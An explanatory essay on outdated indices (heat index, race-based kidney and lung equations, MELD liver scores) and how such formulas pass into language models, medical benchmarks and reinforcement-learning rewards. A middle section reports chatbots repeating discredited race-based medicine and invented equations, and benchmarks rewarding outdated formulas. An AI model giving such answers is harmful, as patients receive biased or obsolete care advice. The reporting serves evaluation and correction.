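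| | Midway: 100°F, 55% humidity | Reference air: 141°F, 1.6 kPa |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | +180 | +180 |
| Heat from the air | +67 | +477 |
| Breathing | −7 | −9 |
| Evaporating sweat | −239 | −648 |

Each column adds up to zero, apart from rounding. The reference air delivers seven times as much heat, but it is so dry that sweat removes nearly three times as much heat.

The polynomial's value for Midway is therefore 17°F too low. At O'Hare, Chicago's other airport, the temperature also reached 100°F, but the humidity was 50%. The polynomial gives 118°F there and the extended index gives 123°F. Five more percentage points of humidity add about 5°F to the polynomial's value and 18°F to the extended index. When sweat is already dripping, the body can only respond by sending more blood to the skin, which can raise the skin's temperature by just a few degrees.

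### Re-ranking American heat waves

Romps and Lu (2022), in *Chronically underestimated*, applied the extended index to weather over the contiguous United States from 1984 to 2020. They used a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a forecasting model, with values every three hours on a 32 km grid. For each place they found the level that the index's daily maximum exceeds about once in 1,000 days. They then ranked heat waves by how far the index rose above that local level and over how large an area. These are the top five, with the highest value each formula gives anywhere in the country.

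| Dates | State with the highest value | Extended index | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17–22 July 2011 | North Dakota | 157°F | 139°F |
| 12–15 July 1995 | Illinois | 154°F | 135°F |
| 31 July–4 August 2011 | Mississippi | 158°F | 139°F |
| 19–20 July 2019 | Iowa | 155°F | 136°F |
| 2–4 July 1997 | Alabama | 145°F | 124°F |

Seven of the ten worst heat waves peaked in the Midwest and three in the South. Most earlier studies, which used temperature alone or an approximation such as the polynomial, found that the South was worst affected. The new formula may not account for all of the difference, because those studies also defined heat waves differently. Ranking the same events with both formulas would separate the two effects.

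The highest values also come from the reanalysis, not from thermometers. *Today's heat waves feel a lot hotter than heat index implies* (2022), the university's press release, says that the Weather Service reported a maximum of 135°F in the 1995 heat wave. But the Weather Service reported 119°F at O'Hare and 125°F at Midway. The polynomial gives 135°F for the worst grid square in Illinois. The Midway comparison is better evidence of the error than the larger figures because it uses the airport's own readings.

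Romps says in the press release that the old and extended indices agree 99.99% of the time. At a federal weather research site on the southern Great Plains, only 0.9% of summer days from 2012 to 2021 included a moment too hot and humid for Steadman's model. If temperatures there rose by 9°F and the relative humidity stayed the same, that share would be 39%. The errors fall on the days when people most need a warning, and those days will become more common as the climate warms.

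Lu and Romps (2025) provide free code for a replacement in *Calculating Heat Stress*. It runs faster than their first version and gives the same values above 80°F. National Geographic's *Why the heat index matters more than just the temperature* reports that the Weather Service still uses a version of the 1979 index.

### Alerts, workplace rules and insurance

The Weather Service considers values above 103°F dangerous and values above 125°F extremely dangerous. At Midway, the polynomial's 124°F is just below the top category, while 141°F is well inside it. At O'Hare, both values are in the lower category. Local forecast offices set their own alert thresholds, often around 105°F, and both airports exceeded that level under either formula. The error is therefore more likely to make an alert too mild than to prevent one.

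Workplace rules use much lower cutoffs. In 2024, OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, proposed a national heat standard that would require employers to take protective measures from a heat index of 80°F and, from 90°F, to also give paid 15-minute breaks at least every two hours. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), OSHA's preliminary view was that these triggers protect workers and broadly match existing state rules. Both triggers are within the range of Steadman's model, because sweat doesn't start to drip until the index reaches at least 95°F, so replacing the polynomial would hardly affect them.

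These triggers may never become law. Johnson (2026), in *New Regulatory Agenda Updates OSHA Standards Action*, reports that OSHA planned to publish a revised proposal by December 2026 and take final action in 2027. Jordan Barab, a former deputy head of the agency, expected a weaker version and thought any standard was highly unlikely to take effect under the current administration. Garza (2026), in *Congress may kill the federal heat rule before OSHA can*, describes how Congress could also stop the rule. For now, OSHA relies on employers' general duty to keep workplaces safe and prioritizes inspections in 55 high-risk industries. Seven states, including California and Maryland, have their own heat rules.

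Some insurance policies pay automatically when a weather measurement reaches a set value, without anyone assessing a loss. Suppose a policy pays roofers $50 for each day the heat index at the nearest airport reaches 130°F. For the Midway reading, the roofers would be paid under the extended index, which gives 141°F, but not under the polynomial, which gives 124°F. The insurer would have set the premium by counting past days that reached 130°F under the polynomial. To switch to the extended index, it would have to recount those days with the new formula and then change either the premium or the cutoff.

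### The people the standard person leaves out

Even a perfectly calculated heat index describes a healthy adult walking in the shade. Lu and Romps call this a best case and expect many people to die at values well below the 200°F that would kill that healthy adult. Their extension deliberately keeps Steadman's assumptions, so it has the same limitation.

Hard shovelling produces roughly 300 watts per square metre of skin, compared with 180 for the walker. By the same equations, a person shovelling in the Midway conditions needs a blood flow of about 5.9 litres a minute, nearly four times the walker's 1.5 and not far below the highest rate on record. The heat index is 141°F for both because the formula has no input for physical work.

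The heat index also does not account for direct sun. UCAR, the research consortium whose climate software includes the polynomial, notes that full sun can raise heat index values by up to 15°F. A roofer in full sun at an official heat index of 88°F, below OSHA's upper trigger, could face the equivalent of 103°F.

Older people tend to sweat less and have weaker circulation, so they reach their limits sooner than the ideal walker the index assumes. An airport reading is also a poor guide to the temperature in a top-floor flat without air conditioning. The 1995 heat wave killed at least 465 people in Chicago, and even a correct index would not have measured the heat inside their homes.

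### Wet-bulb globe temperature and HeatRisk

The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Assessment of Heat Stress and Heat Stress Indices* (2011) attributes heat stress to air temperature, radiant heat, humidity, air movement, clothing and activity. The heat index uses only air temperature and humidity as inputs, and fixes or idealises the rest. De Freitas and Grigorieva (2017) compare 165 of the many other combinations researchers have proposed.

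The main alternative for workplaces is wet-bulb globe temperature (WBGT). Outdoors it is:

WBGT = 0.7 × wet-bulb + 0.2 × globe + 0.1 × air temperature

The wet-bulb reading comes from a thermometer in a wet wick, exposed to the sun and wind, and shows how much cooling evaporation can provide. The globe reading comes from a thermometer inside a black sphere, which the sun heats. WBGT therefore responds to sunshine and wind, but it has to be measured with special instruments or estimated from weather data.

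Work enters through the cutoff. For workers used to the heat, the federal institute for workplace health research recommends a limit of

limit in °C = 56.7 − 11.5 × log₁₀(M)

where M is the heat the worker's body produces, in watts. The limit is a WBGT of 30.2°C (86°F) for light work at 200 watts and 26.8°C (80°F) for heavy work at 400 watts.

Tustin and colleagues tested these limits in a 2018 review for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), using 25 cases of heat illness among outdoor workers and WBGT estimates from weather records. Conditions had exceeded the limits in all 14 fatal cases and in 8 of the 11 others. They suggested a heat index of 85°F as a warning level when WBGT is unavailable, which is lower than OSHA's proposed upper trigger. The study included only workers who became ill, so it can't show how often the limits would stop work on days when nobody was in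 danger.

OSHA's 2024 proposal would let employers use either the heat index or WBGT. Occupational Health & Safety's *The Heat Stress Standard and the Employer's Decision Dilemma* (2026) argues that this choice may matter more than the regulation itself. On sunny days, a roofing employer who uses the heat index will usually have to act later than one who uses WBGT, even though both follow the rule.

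For the general public, the Weather Service and the CDC have developed HeatRisk, a forecast with five levels from 0 to 4. It is based on how unusual the heat is for the place and time of year, how long it will last, whether nights will bring relief, and CDC data on the temperatures at which illness and deaths have risen in each area. A hot spell in May can therefore rank higher than the same temperatures in August, when people are more used to them. This is closer to what a health department needs than the heat index, which is calculated for a single hypothetical person walking. Because health data helped to set the levels, a fair test of HeatRisk would have to use deaths from later years.

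| | Heat index | WBGT | HeatRisk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunshine | No | Yes | No |
| Physical work | Fixed at walking pace | Through the limit | No |
| Local climate and season | No | Only through workers' acclimatisation | Yes |
| Basis for the danger levels | Model of a healthy adult | Research on heat strain at work | Local temperatures and health data |

None of the three covers everyone. HeatRisk gives a roofer and an office worker in the same town the same level, and WBGT limits assume a worker who is fit for the job. Scimex's *Current measures of heat waves fail to capture heat wave severity* summarises a study that compared several indices. The researchers preferred another one, the lethal heat stress index, because it works better in dry regions. They added that age, illness and access to cooling change the danger for people in the same area.

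## Old formulas in language models and medical benchmarks

Programmers deliberately copied the heat index polynomial from one program into another, but an AI system can also take in an old index without anyone choosing it. This can happen because developers build such systems from records, texts and test questions that already contain the index. Most of the evidence comes from medicine. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026) reports that at least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity as an input.

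An index can enter an AI system by five routes.

| Route | What the developer does | Kidney example |
|---|---|---|
| Input column | Trains a model on records that include the index | A model predicts kidney failure from estimated GFR |
| Training label | Uses the index to define the right answer | A model learns to detect "GFR below 60" |
| Text | Trains a language model on articles and textbooks | A chatbot recommends the race multiplier |
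| Coded tool | Gives the model a calculator to run | The calculator contains the 2009 equation |
| Answer key | Grades or trains the model on computed answers | A test counts the MDRD result as correct |

### Estimated GFR as an input and as a label

Models that predict illness usually learn from hospital records, which contain the results of whatever equation the laboratory used at the time. In *Enhancing end-stage renal disease outcome prediction*, Li and Padman (2025) trained a neural network to predict which patients with chronic kidney disease would develop kidney failure. Because their records ran from 2009 to 2018, they used the 2009 equation for estimated GFR. Estimated GFR was an input to the model. It also determined patients' disease stages, which were used to select patients for the study and as further inputs.

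With the old equation, the model made 33 wrong predictions among 1,422 patients. With the 2021 equation it made 28, but only seven patients had wrong predictions both times, so 26 errors disappeared and 21 new ones appeared. Chance may explain some of this change, since a neural network trained twice on the same data also makes slightly different errors. The second run may also have covered fewer patients, because 28 errors at the reported rate of 2.28% implies about 1,230 people. Li and Padman conclude that the new equation reduced racial bias, but the evidence is weak. It relies on a fall from four errors to one among Black patients, and their counts by race don't add up to the totals. They concede that these numbers are too small for firm conclusions.

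An old equation does more damage when it is used to label data, because it then defines what counts as correct. Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect kidney disease using 2015 results and labels everyone with an estimated GFR below 60 as ill. Under the 2009 equation, a 55-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL has an estimate of 56 and is labeled ill. If his record lists him as Black, his estimate is 65 and he is labeled healthy. The 2021 equation gives 59 in both cases. A model trained on the old labels learns this difference as though it reflected kidney function, and it scores better for reproducing it when tested against labels from the same records.

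Removing race from a model's inputs may not stop the model from reproducing labels that depend on race, because other inputs can reveal it. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* notes that some AI models can predict a patient's race from chest X-rays or heart ultrasounds with high accuracy, although people can see no sign of it in the images.

### What chatbots repeated in 2023

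Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge collections of text. A formula that doctors used for twenty years appears in textbooks, guidelines and lecture notes, and few authors withdraw these when the formula changes.

Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of the consequences in *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*. Between May and August 2023, they asked ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions, five times each. Two doctors read all 180 answers and marked those containing discredited claims about race, and a third settled disagreements.

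When Omiye and colleagues asked "How do I calculate eGFR?", both ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 recommended using race in some runs, although the question didn't mention it. This advice was out of date, because the American kidney societies had dropped the race multiplier about 20 months earlier. Some answers justified using race by citing differences in muscle. Omiye and colleagues call this explanation false, but the evidence on muscle is too mixed to support that.

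All four chatbots gave race-based answers to questions about the lung capacity of a Black man or woman, and none did when the question left race out. One GPT-4 answer put normal values for Black people 10–15% lower than for white people. The American Thoracic Society had abandoned race-specific values only that year, so most of the models' training text probably predated the change. Some answers also contained invented equations. The faults often appeared in only some of the five runs, so a developer who asks each question once can miss them.

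*A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* describes a later test of Google's medical models, Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2, on the same nine questions. Med-PaLM 2's answers on lung capacity contained no inappropriate race-based content, but some of the faults that Omiye and colleagues had reported remained. The raters often disagreed about them, and no more than three of the five reported bias in any one answer.

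### Recovering the multiplier from 20,000 answers

A chatbot's explanation of a formula doesn't show what number it would give for a patient. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, measured the numbers directly:

1. They invented 20,000 patients, each with a random age, sex, creatinine level and race, either White or Black. Because they drew each item independently, race was unrelated to the others.
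2. They turned each patient into a short prompt, such as "58 year old White female, serum creatinine 0.8 mg/dL", and asked for the estimated GFR and nothing else.
3. They collected one estimate per patient from each of three models, in separate requests so that no answer could influence the next.
4. They fitted the CKD-EPI formula, including its race term, to each model's answers. The fitted race term is the multiplier that the model applies on average to Black patients.

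The last step is nearly the same regression that produced the original multiplier, with a language model's answers in place of measured GFR.

| Source of the estimates | Multiplier for Black patients | 95% confidence interval | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.153 | 1.149–1.158 | 111.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 | 1.224–1.230 | 108.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 | 1.005–1.010 | 96.2 |
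| 2009 equation | 1.159 | | 97.4 |
| 2021 equation | None | | 92.7 |

GPT-4's multiplier is almost the same as the one in the 2009 equation. Claude's is larger and closer to the 1.212 in the older MDRD equation. These similarities don't prove where the models learned their multipliers. If a White patient's estimated GFR were 18, a Black patient with the same blood test result would get an estimate of 20.8 from GPT-4, 22.1 from Claude and 18.1 from Gemini. Only Gemini's estimate is below the cutoff of 20 for the American transplant list.

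The models' answers bunched around certain values, and GPT-4's average was well above that of either equation, so the models were not simply running an old equation. Half the invented patients were Black, so without the multiplier GPT-4's average would still have been about 104, or 12% above that of the 2021 equation. GPT-4 therefore tended to overestimate White patients' kidney function too, and the multiplier raised its estimates for Black patients further.

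Han and colleagues found a much weaker effect when they repeated the experiment for lung function. GPT-4's estimates of the total volume a person can breathe out were 0.013 litres lower for Black men than for White men, and 0.162 litres lower for Black women than for White women. The old 15% cut would take 0.6 litres off a prediction of 4 litres. In 2023 GPT-4 had described an adjustment of about that size, but it applied very little of it when asked for a number, so developers need to test both a model's descriptions and its numerical estimates.

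All three models date from 2023 or 2024, and their makers have since released several newer generations. The prompt also made the models answer immediately, while current models often work through a problem or run code first. The multipliers show that a model can learn a coefficient from text, but they don't describe the models people use in late 2026.

Tests of newer models often don't examine which equation a model uses to estimate GFR. *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support* used 100 invented kidney patients to check whether GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models noticed missing drugs. GPT-5.4 found 91.4% of the missing drugs and Gemini 81.9%. The cases already gave each patient's estimated GFR, so the models didn't have to choose an equation. In real use, they would rely on whichever one the laboratory had used. Han and colleagues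 have published their code, so a developer could repeat their experiment on a current model.

### The answer key of MedCalc-Bench

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions and answers that developers use to compare AI models. *MEDCALC-BENCH* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests medical calculations. In each of its 1,047 test questions, the model receives a patient's notes and must calculate a value such as a kidney estimate or a risk score. It has to supply the formula, find the inputs in the notes and do the arithmetic. For most equations, any answer within 5% of the key counts as correct. GPT-4, the best model in the original test, reached 50.9%.

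The questions cover 55 calculators listed as "popular" on MDCalc, a website that many doctors use. A formula can be popular even if guidelines no longer recommend it. One of the 55 is the MDRD kidney equation, including its race multiplier. The benchmark has since become influential. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic reported results on it when launching Claude for Healthcare.

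*Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) compares all 55 formulas with current guidelines and research and raises concerns about 16 of them.

| Concern | Calculators |
|---|---|
| A guideline has replaced the formula | Framingham heart risk, MDRD, MELD-Na for liver transplants, SIRS for sepsis |
| Current in the United States, replaced in Europe | CHA₂DS₂-VASc stroke risk |
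| Unreliable for some uses or patients | Cockcroft–Gault, LDL cholesterol, calcium corrected for albumin, Bazett's heart-rhythm formula |
| Disputed coefficients | Ideal body weight, adjusted body weight, water deficit, sodium corrected for glucose |
| A newer version exists | APACHE II, Caprini and Charlson scores |

The benchmark's correct answers come from these same formulas, so a model is marked correct for reproducing an outdated formula. For the 55-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6 whose record lists him as Black, the MDRD equation gives 21.4, so the benchmark would accept anything from 20.3 to 22.5. The 2021 equation gives 19.1, which would count as wrong. In the version that Ocampo Osorio and colleagues used, each calculator has 20 of the 1,100 questions, so the four replaced formulas account for 7.3% of the total score.

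One person carried out this audit, and the team calls it preliminary. The four replacements are the easiest part to check because each refers to a named guideline, but even they need qualifying. MELD-Na remains in use outside the American transplant system, and a 2021 international sepsis guideline still accepts SIRS for screening. A model that applies the MDRD equation when a question names it has answered correctly, but the total score does not measure how well the model would estimate a patient's kidney function today.

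Some formulas that guidelines have not replaced may be worse than the ones they have. The calcium correction is meant to estimate calcium more accurately in patients with low albumin. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues cite a study of 22,658 patients in Alberta in which corrected results agreed with a direct measurement 63.0% of the time, compared with 74.5% for uncorrected results. The constants for ideal body weight, which is used to calculate some drug doses, were not derived from data.

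A current formula can also be coded incorrectly. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's programs. The code for the 2021 kidney equation used the women's constant, 0.7, for men instead of 0.9. This makes the estimate 26% too low for every man with a creatinine of 0.9 or more, a larger error than the old multiplier could cause. The man with a creatinine of 3.6 would get 14.1 instead of 19.1. A misspelled variable name also removed the points for liver disease from every patient who had it.

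Corrections create a further problem because people keep using different copies of the benchmark. Krohn-Grimberghe replaced MELD-Na with its successor, MELD 3.0, while Ocampo Osorio and colleagues kept the old formula and flagged it. They also found three copies of the benchmark that differ on a few dozen questions, so the same answer can be right in one copy and wrong in another.

### When the answer key supplies the reward

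Developers also use benchmarks for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a question several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring kind of attempt more likely. For a calculation, the score is usually:

reward = 1 if |answer − key| ≤ tolerance × key, and 0 otherwise

If the answer key is the MDRD result of 21.4, an attempt that applies the race multiplier scores 1. An attempt that uses the 2021 equation scores 0, and so does one that uses MDRD without the multiplier and gets 17.7. Training on many such questions makes the model more likely to apply the multiplier, though no developer decided that it should.

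*MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (Mao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a training program of this kind with more than 700 calculation tasks. The program generates fictional patients, computes each answer from a stored formula and rewards the model only if its answer is within 1%. This narrow tolerance makes the choice of formula version matter more. For the same man, if his record does not list him as Black, the MDRD equation gives 17.7 and the 2009 equation gives 17.9. Those answers are within 5% of each other, but not within 1%. Some prompts include the formula, which trains the model to apply what it is given. Others leave it out, which trains the model to memorise the stored version.

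Ye and colleagues tested how much a faulty answer key matters in training. They first had several copies of an AI model, with web search and a calculator, work out the answers again from the patients' notes. They concluded that at least 27% of the original test answers were probably wrong or impossible to compute. Doctors then calculated 50 of the most disputed answers themselves. The doctors' answers matched the new ones in 74% of cases and the original ones in 20%.

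Ye and colleagues then trained two identical copies of a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on 4,593 questions, with rewards based on the original answers for one copy and the recomputed answers for the other. Both copies scored 28% on the doctors' 50 questions before training. Afterward, the copy trained on the original answers scored 38.4%, and the copy trained on the recomputed answers scored 51.9%. The gap was 8.7 percentage points on a larger test and about 1 point on related medical tests.

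The faulty answers came from misread notes, script errors and questions without enough information, not from outdated formulas. The experiment therefore shows that a model learns errors from its rewards, but it does not measure how strongly a model would learn an old coefficient. A model could learn an old coefficient more easily, because an outdated formula is wrong in the same way every time, while misread notes produce scattered errors. The small effect on related tests suggests that the damage may be mostly limited to the formulas in the training set. Both conclusions are tentative, because the experiment used one small model and 50 hard cases, each judged by a single doctor.

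A faulty answer key also makes good models look worse. Ye and colleagues graded four leading models in February 2026. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original answers and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the corrected ones.

### Do verified tools solve the problem?

One reply is that language models should run a checked calculator instead of recalling formulas and doing the arithmetic themselves. There is good evidence that this improves accuracy. When Krohn-Grimberghe added the formula to each prompt, the score of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues wrote code for 22 of the calculators, and with the right inputs it gave the benchmark's answer in all 440 cases. They also gave Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, the formulas and inputs for all 55 calculators. It scored 83.5% when it did the arithmetic itself and 90.5% when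 it wrote a short program instead.

More than half of that improvement came from the four outdated formulas. The model's score on them rose from 36.5% to 90.0%, probably because three of them need powers or logarithms, which language models often get wrong. Four calculators is a small sample, but the result shows that a tool can remove arithmetic errors while still using whatever version of the formula it was given. An MDRD calculator will give 21.4 for the man in the example every time, whereas a model that does its own arithmetic may give different answers, which would at least alert a careful user that something is wrong.

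Checking the formulas is also difficult. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues reviewed the 55 formula descriptions they had given the models and found that 28 were wrong or incomplete. Ten could not reproduce the benchmark's answer. Four related calculators had the formula for a different quantity. The team corrected the descriptions and reran the tests, but a hospital that installs ready-made tools may never check their formulas.

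Tools still have a clear advantage over a model's memory. A programmer can open a calculator, see which equation it contains and replace it for every user at once, whereas the multiplier GPT-4 learned from its training text isn't in a single line of code that anyone could edit. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues argue that every calculator should take the source and version of its formula as explicit inputs. For the CHA₂DS₂-VASc stroke score, the software would also need to know where the doctor practises, because American guidelines keep the point for female sex and the European guideline drops it.

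## Why some indices are revised in years and others in decades

The score that ranks Americans waiting for a liver transplant has had two new formulas since 2002. OPTN, the national transplant network, can switch every patient to a new formula on the same day, although even this score kept one of its faults for 21 years. By contrast, about a third of American laboratories had not adopted the 2021 kidney equation two years after its release, and most mortgage lenders will wait until 2028 for a credit score that their regulator approved in 2022.

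### From a shunt procedure to the liver waiting list

Severe scarring of the liver, or cirrhosis, raises the pressure in the veins that lead to it. Doctors can relieve the pressure with a shunt, a channel through the liver, but the procedure shortens some patients' lives. Malinchoc, Kamath and colleagues (2000) studied the survival of 231 shunt patients at four American medical centres in *A model to predict poor survival in patients undergoing transjugular intrahepatic portosystemic shunts*. Their formula for predicting survival became the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, or MELD.

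At that time the transplant network sorted patients with cirrhosis into only three categories of urgency. With nearly 20,000 people on the list, waiting time usually decided who got a liver. Kamath and Kim (2007), two of MELD's developers, write in *The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD)* that the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, called in 1998 for objective criteria and less weight on waiting time, and that the shunt formula was a ready candidate.

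The developers first tried it on patients unlike those in the derivation population. *A model to predict survival in patients with end-stage liver disease* (2001) reports results for hospital inpatients, outpatients, people with a different liver disease and patients from the 1980s. The C statistic for death within three months ranged from 0.78 to 0.87. The network adopted MELD on 27 February 2002:

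MELD = 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 6.43

Bilirubin is a pigment that builds up in the blood when the liver fails, and INR measures how slowly the blood clots. Creatinine, the waste product in the kidney equations, is included because failing kidneys make death more likely. The network treated any value below 1 as 1, which prevents negative scores. It also treated any creatinine above 4 mg/dL as 4. Kamath and Kim acknowledge that nobody had validated these limits.

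Deaths on the waiting list fell from 2,046 in 2001 to 1,364 in 2005, while the number of available livers rose by only about 10%. One analysis found no such fall among patients with sudden liver failure, whom the network ranks without MELD, so the new ranking probably explains part of the improvement.

### Sodium and the points women lost

Low sodium in the blood also predicts death in these patients. *Validation of MELD 3.0 and ReMELD-Na scoring systems* dates a version of MELD with sodium to 2007, but OPTN didn't adopt one until January 2016. In *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation*, Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues (2026) cite a 27% fall in waiting-list mortality after that change. If that figure is roughly right, some patients died because of the nine-year delay.

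The 2016 version did not address the problem with creatinine. Women have less muscle on average, so they produce less creatinine, which makes their kidneys look healthier than they are. Under the 2021 kidney equation, a woman's creatinine is about 21% lower than that of a man of the same age with the same kidney function. In the original MELD, that lowers her score by 9.57 × ln(1/0.79), or about 2.3 points. Di Napoli and colleagues cite a reduction of up to 2.4 points.

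*Systematic Sex-Based Inequity in the MELD Score-Based Allocation System for Liver Transplantation* covers 25,943 patients on the German waiting list between 2003 and 2017. Women received transplants at a rate 11% lower than men's before Germany began allocating livers by MELD, and 23% lower afterwards. Creatinine explained only part of this. Men more often received exception points, which doctors can request for conditions whose danger MELD doesn't measure, such as liver cancer. Women's shorter height mattered most, because a large donor's liver may not fit a small patient.

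### What MELD 3.0 changed

For *MELD 3.0*, Kim, Mannalithara and colleagues (2021) refitted the score on everyone who joined the American list from 2016 to 2018. A Korean study, *Comparison of Mortality Prediction Between the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease-3.0 (MELD-3.0)* and a rival score, gives the formula:

MELD 3.0 = 1.33 [if female] + 4.56 × ln(bilirubin) + 0.82 × (137 − Na) − 0.24 × (137 − Na) × ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 × ln(INR) + 11.14 × ln(creatinine) + 1.85 × (3.5 − albumin) − 1.83 × (3.5 − albumin) × ln(creatinine) + 6

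Na is sodium in mmol/L, and albumin is in g/dL. The cap on creatinine fell from 4 to 3.

A hypothetical man and woman of the same age have equal kidney function, which gives him a creatinine of 2.0 and her a creatinine of 1.57. Both have a bilirubin of 4, an INR of 1.8, a sodium of 133 and an albumin of 3.0.

| | Man | Woman | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MELD | 24.9 | 22.6 | 2.3 |
| MELD 3.0 | 27.6 | 26.5 | 1.1 |

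The new formula halves the gap for this pair. It can't close the gap for everyone, because every woman gets the same 1.33 points while the loss from creatinine varies. A woman with a creatinine of 0.7 also gets the points, even though the old formula put her at no disadvantage to a man with equally healthy kidneys. OPTN gives the points to both boys and girls aged 12 to 17 because it found no difference between the sexes at that age.

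The overall gain in accuracy was small. The C statistic rose from 0.862 to 0.869, and in a simulation the number of deaths on the list fell less than 1%, from 7,850 to 7,788. But the refit moved a net 8.8% of the patients who had died into a higher priority tier, and the benefit was greatest for women.

### Results since July 2023

OPTN switched to the new formula on 13 July 2023. *MELD 3.0 and PELD-CR 12 Month Monitoring Report* (Plasencia, 2025) compares the years before and after. Its rates are per 100 years that patients spent on the list.

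| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplants | 78.7 | 112.0 | 92.4 | 108.9 |
| Deaths, or removals as too sick | 19.5 | 20.6 | 16.9 | 17.2 |

Women's transplant rate caught up with men's, but their rate of death or removal did not. That rate rose slightly in both sexes, though neither rise was statistically significant. The number of women who died or became too sick for a transplant fell from 712 to 667, but the total time women spent waiting fell faster, so the rate rose.

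*Updated Model Reduces Liver Transplant Disparities for Women*, from the American Association for the Study of Liver Diseases (AASLD), gives a more favourable result. The share of women who died or became too sick for a transplant within 90 days fell from 14.4% to 9.1%, and the share of men from 9.9% to 7.7%. New techniques for preserving livers had increased the supply, so the formula can't account for all of the improvement.

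The improvement in women's access to transplants may be fading. *Sex and body size disparities under MELD 3.0* (Tanaka, Shane and Lai, 2025) covers 60,159 transplant candidates. When the formula changed, women's odds of a transplant improved by 36% more than men's. Three months later the figure was 18%, and by September 2024 the advantage had gone. The *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report* (Kwong, Lake and colleagues) shows men slightly ahead again, with 111.8 transplants per 100 years of waiting compared with 108.8 for women. Women still died on the list more often, with 15.0 deaths per 100 years of waiting compared with 12.4 for men.

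Di Napoli and colleagues conclude that MELD 3.0 failed to close the survival gap, but their evidence is weaker than that conclusion requires. Women's chance of surviving 180 days on the waiting list was 0.95 percentage points below men's before the change and 0.51 points below it afterwards, a difference well within the margin of error. They also say that both comparison periods lasted 443 days, but the dates they give are about 320 and 420 days apart.

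Height better explains the remaining disadvantage. When Tanaka and colleagues adjusted for it, the difference in transplant rates between the sexes disappeared. Even if the score predicted death perfectly, a short patient would still have to wait for a liver that fits. Part of the disadvantage therefore comes from the rules for offering livers, and a new coefficient for creatinine could not remove that part.

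### The cases side by side

| Index | Built | Fault shown | Replaced | Type of fault | Who controls the formula | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELD without sodium | 2000 | 2007 | 2016 | Missing input | OPTN | Priority for a liver |
| MELD for women | 2000 | 2021 at the latest | 2023 | Creatinine means different things in men and women | OPTN | Priority for a liver |
| Kidney equations with race | 1999 and 2009 | Disputed, under review from 2020 | 2021 | Group coefficient | Researchers publish, laboratories choose | Diagnosis, drug doses, transplant waiting time |
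| Lung values by race | 1974 to 2012 | Partly in 1974 | 2022, but not in every rule | Choice of what is normal | Researchers publish, agencies and clinics choose | Disability pay, jobs, surgery |
| BMI cutoffs | 1993 | 2004 | Not generally | Cutoff and missing inputs | Nobody owns the formula, WHO set the cutoffs | Access to drugs and surgery |
| Classic FICO | Mid-2000s or earlier | 2021, in a similar score | Partly, from 2026 | Sparse records, old data | FICO, with a federal regulator deciding on its use | Mortgage approvals and fees |
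| Heat index polynomial | 1990 | 2022 | No | Use outside its range | National Weather Service | Heat alerts |

The dates for "fault shown" are the least certain. Experts still disagree about whether the race term made kidney estimates worse on average. The 1974 lung study already contained evidence against adjusting for race in tests of fitness for work, but guideline writers ignored it. Di Napoli and colleagues describe women's disadvantage as a research theme throughout the MELD years, so 2021, when the refit appeared, is a late date for when that fault was shown.

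Revision can be delayed before a better formula exists or after. Women waited 21 years for a liver score that took account of their sex, but only the last two came after the publication of MELD 3.0. The Weather Service still has not adopted the extended heat index, which has been available since 2022.

### One owner

When one organization owns an index, the switch to a new version is fast. OPTN writes the rules for allocating livers and runs the computer that calculates the scores. From 15 June 2023, hospitals could enter the extra data that MELD 3.0 needed, and four weeks later OPTN changed the formula for everyone. OPTN's *Improving Liver Allocation* warned hospitals that a patient with missing laboratory values would drop to a score of 6, the lowest on the scale.

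The kidney equation allows a closer comparison, because the same formula was used both with and without such an owner. OPTN banned race-based versions from the transplant list ten months after the task force recommended dropping them. Laboratories could choose for themselves, and many were slower to switch. Where nobody is in charge, an old version may never disappear. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues note that intensive care units still widely use APACHE II, a 1985 score for the risk of death, although researchers re-estimated the model on newer patients in 2006. The original 1987 weights of the Charlson index, which summarises a patient's other illnesses, also remain common despite a 2011 revision.

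But an owner that controls an index may still not revise it. The Weather Service could replace its polynomial without asking lenders, laboratories or insurers. OPTN's separate score for children under 12, called PELD, is a stronger example. OPTN adopted it in 2002 and left it unchanged until 2023, according to Plasencia, although research suggested that it understated children's risk of dying. The adult and child scores had the same owner and the same rules, but only the adult score changed in 2016.

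### Recorded outcomes

MELD predicts whether a patient will die soon after joining the list, which the network records anyway, so Kim and colleagues could refit it without recruiting anyone. Regular records also show when a formula is becoming less accurate. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* reports that this happened to MELD and its sodium version as the causes of liver disease changed.

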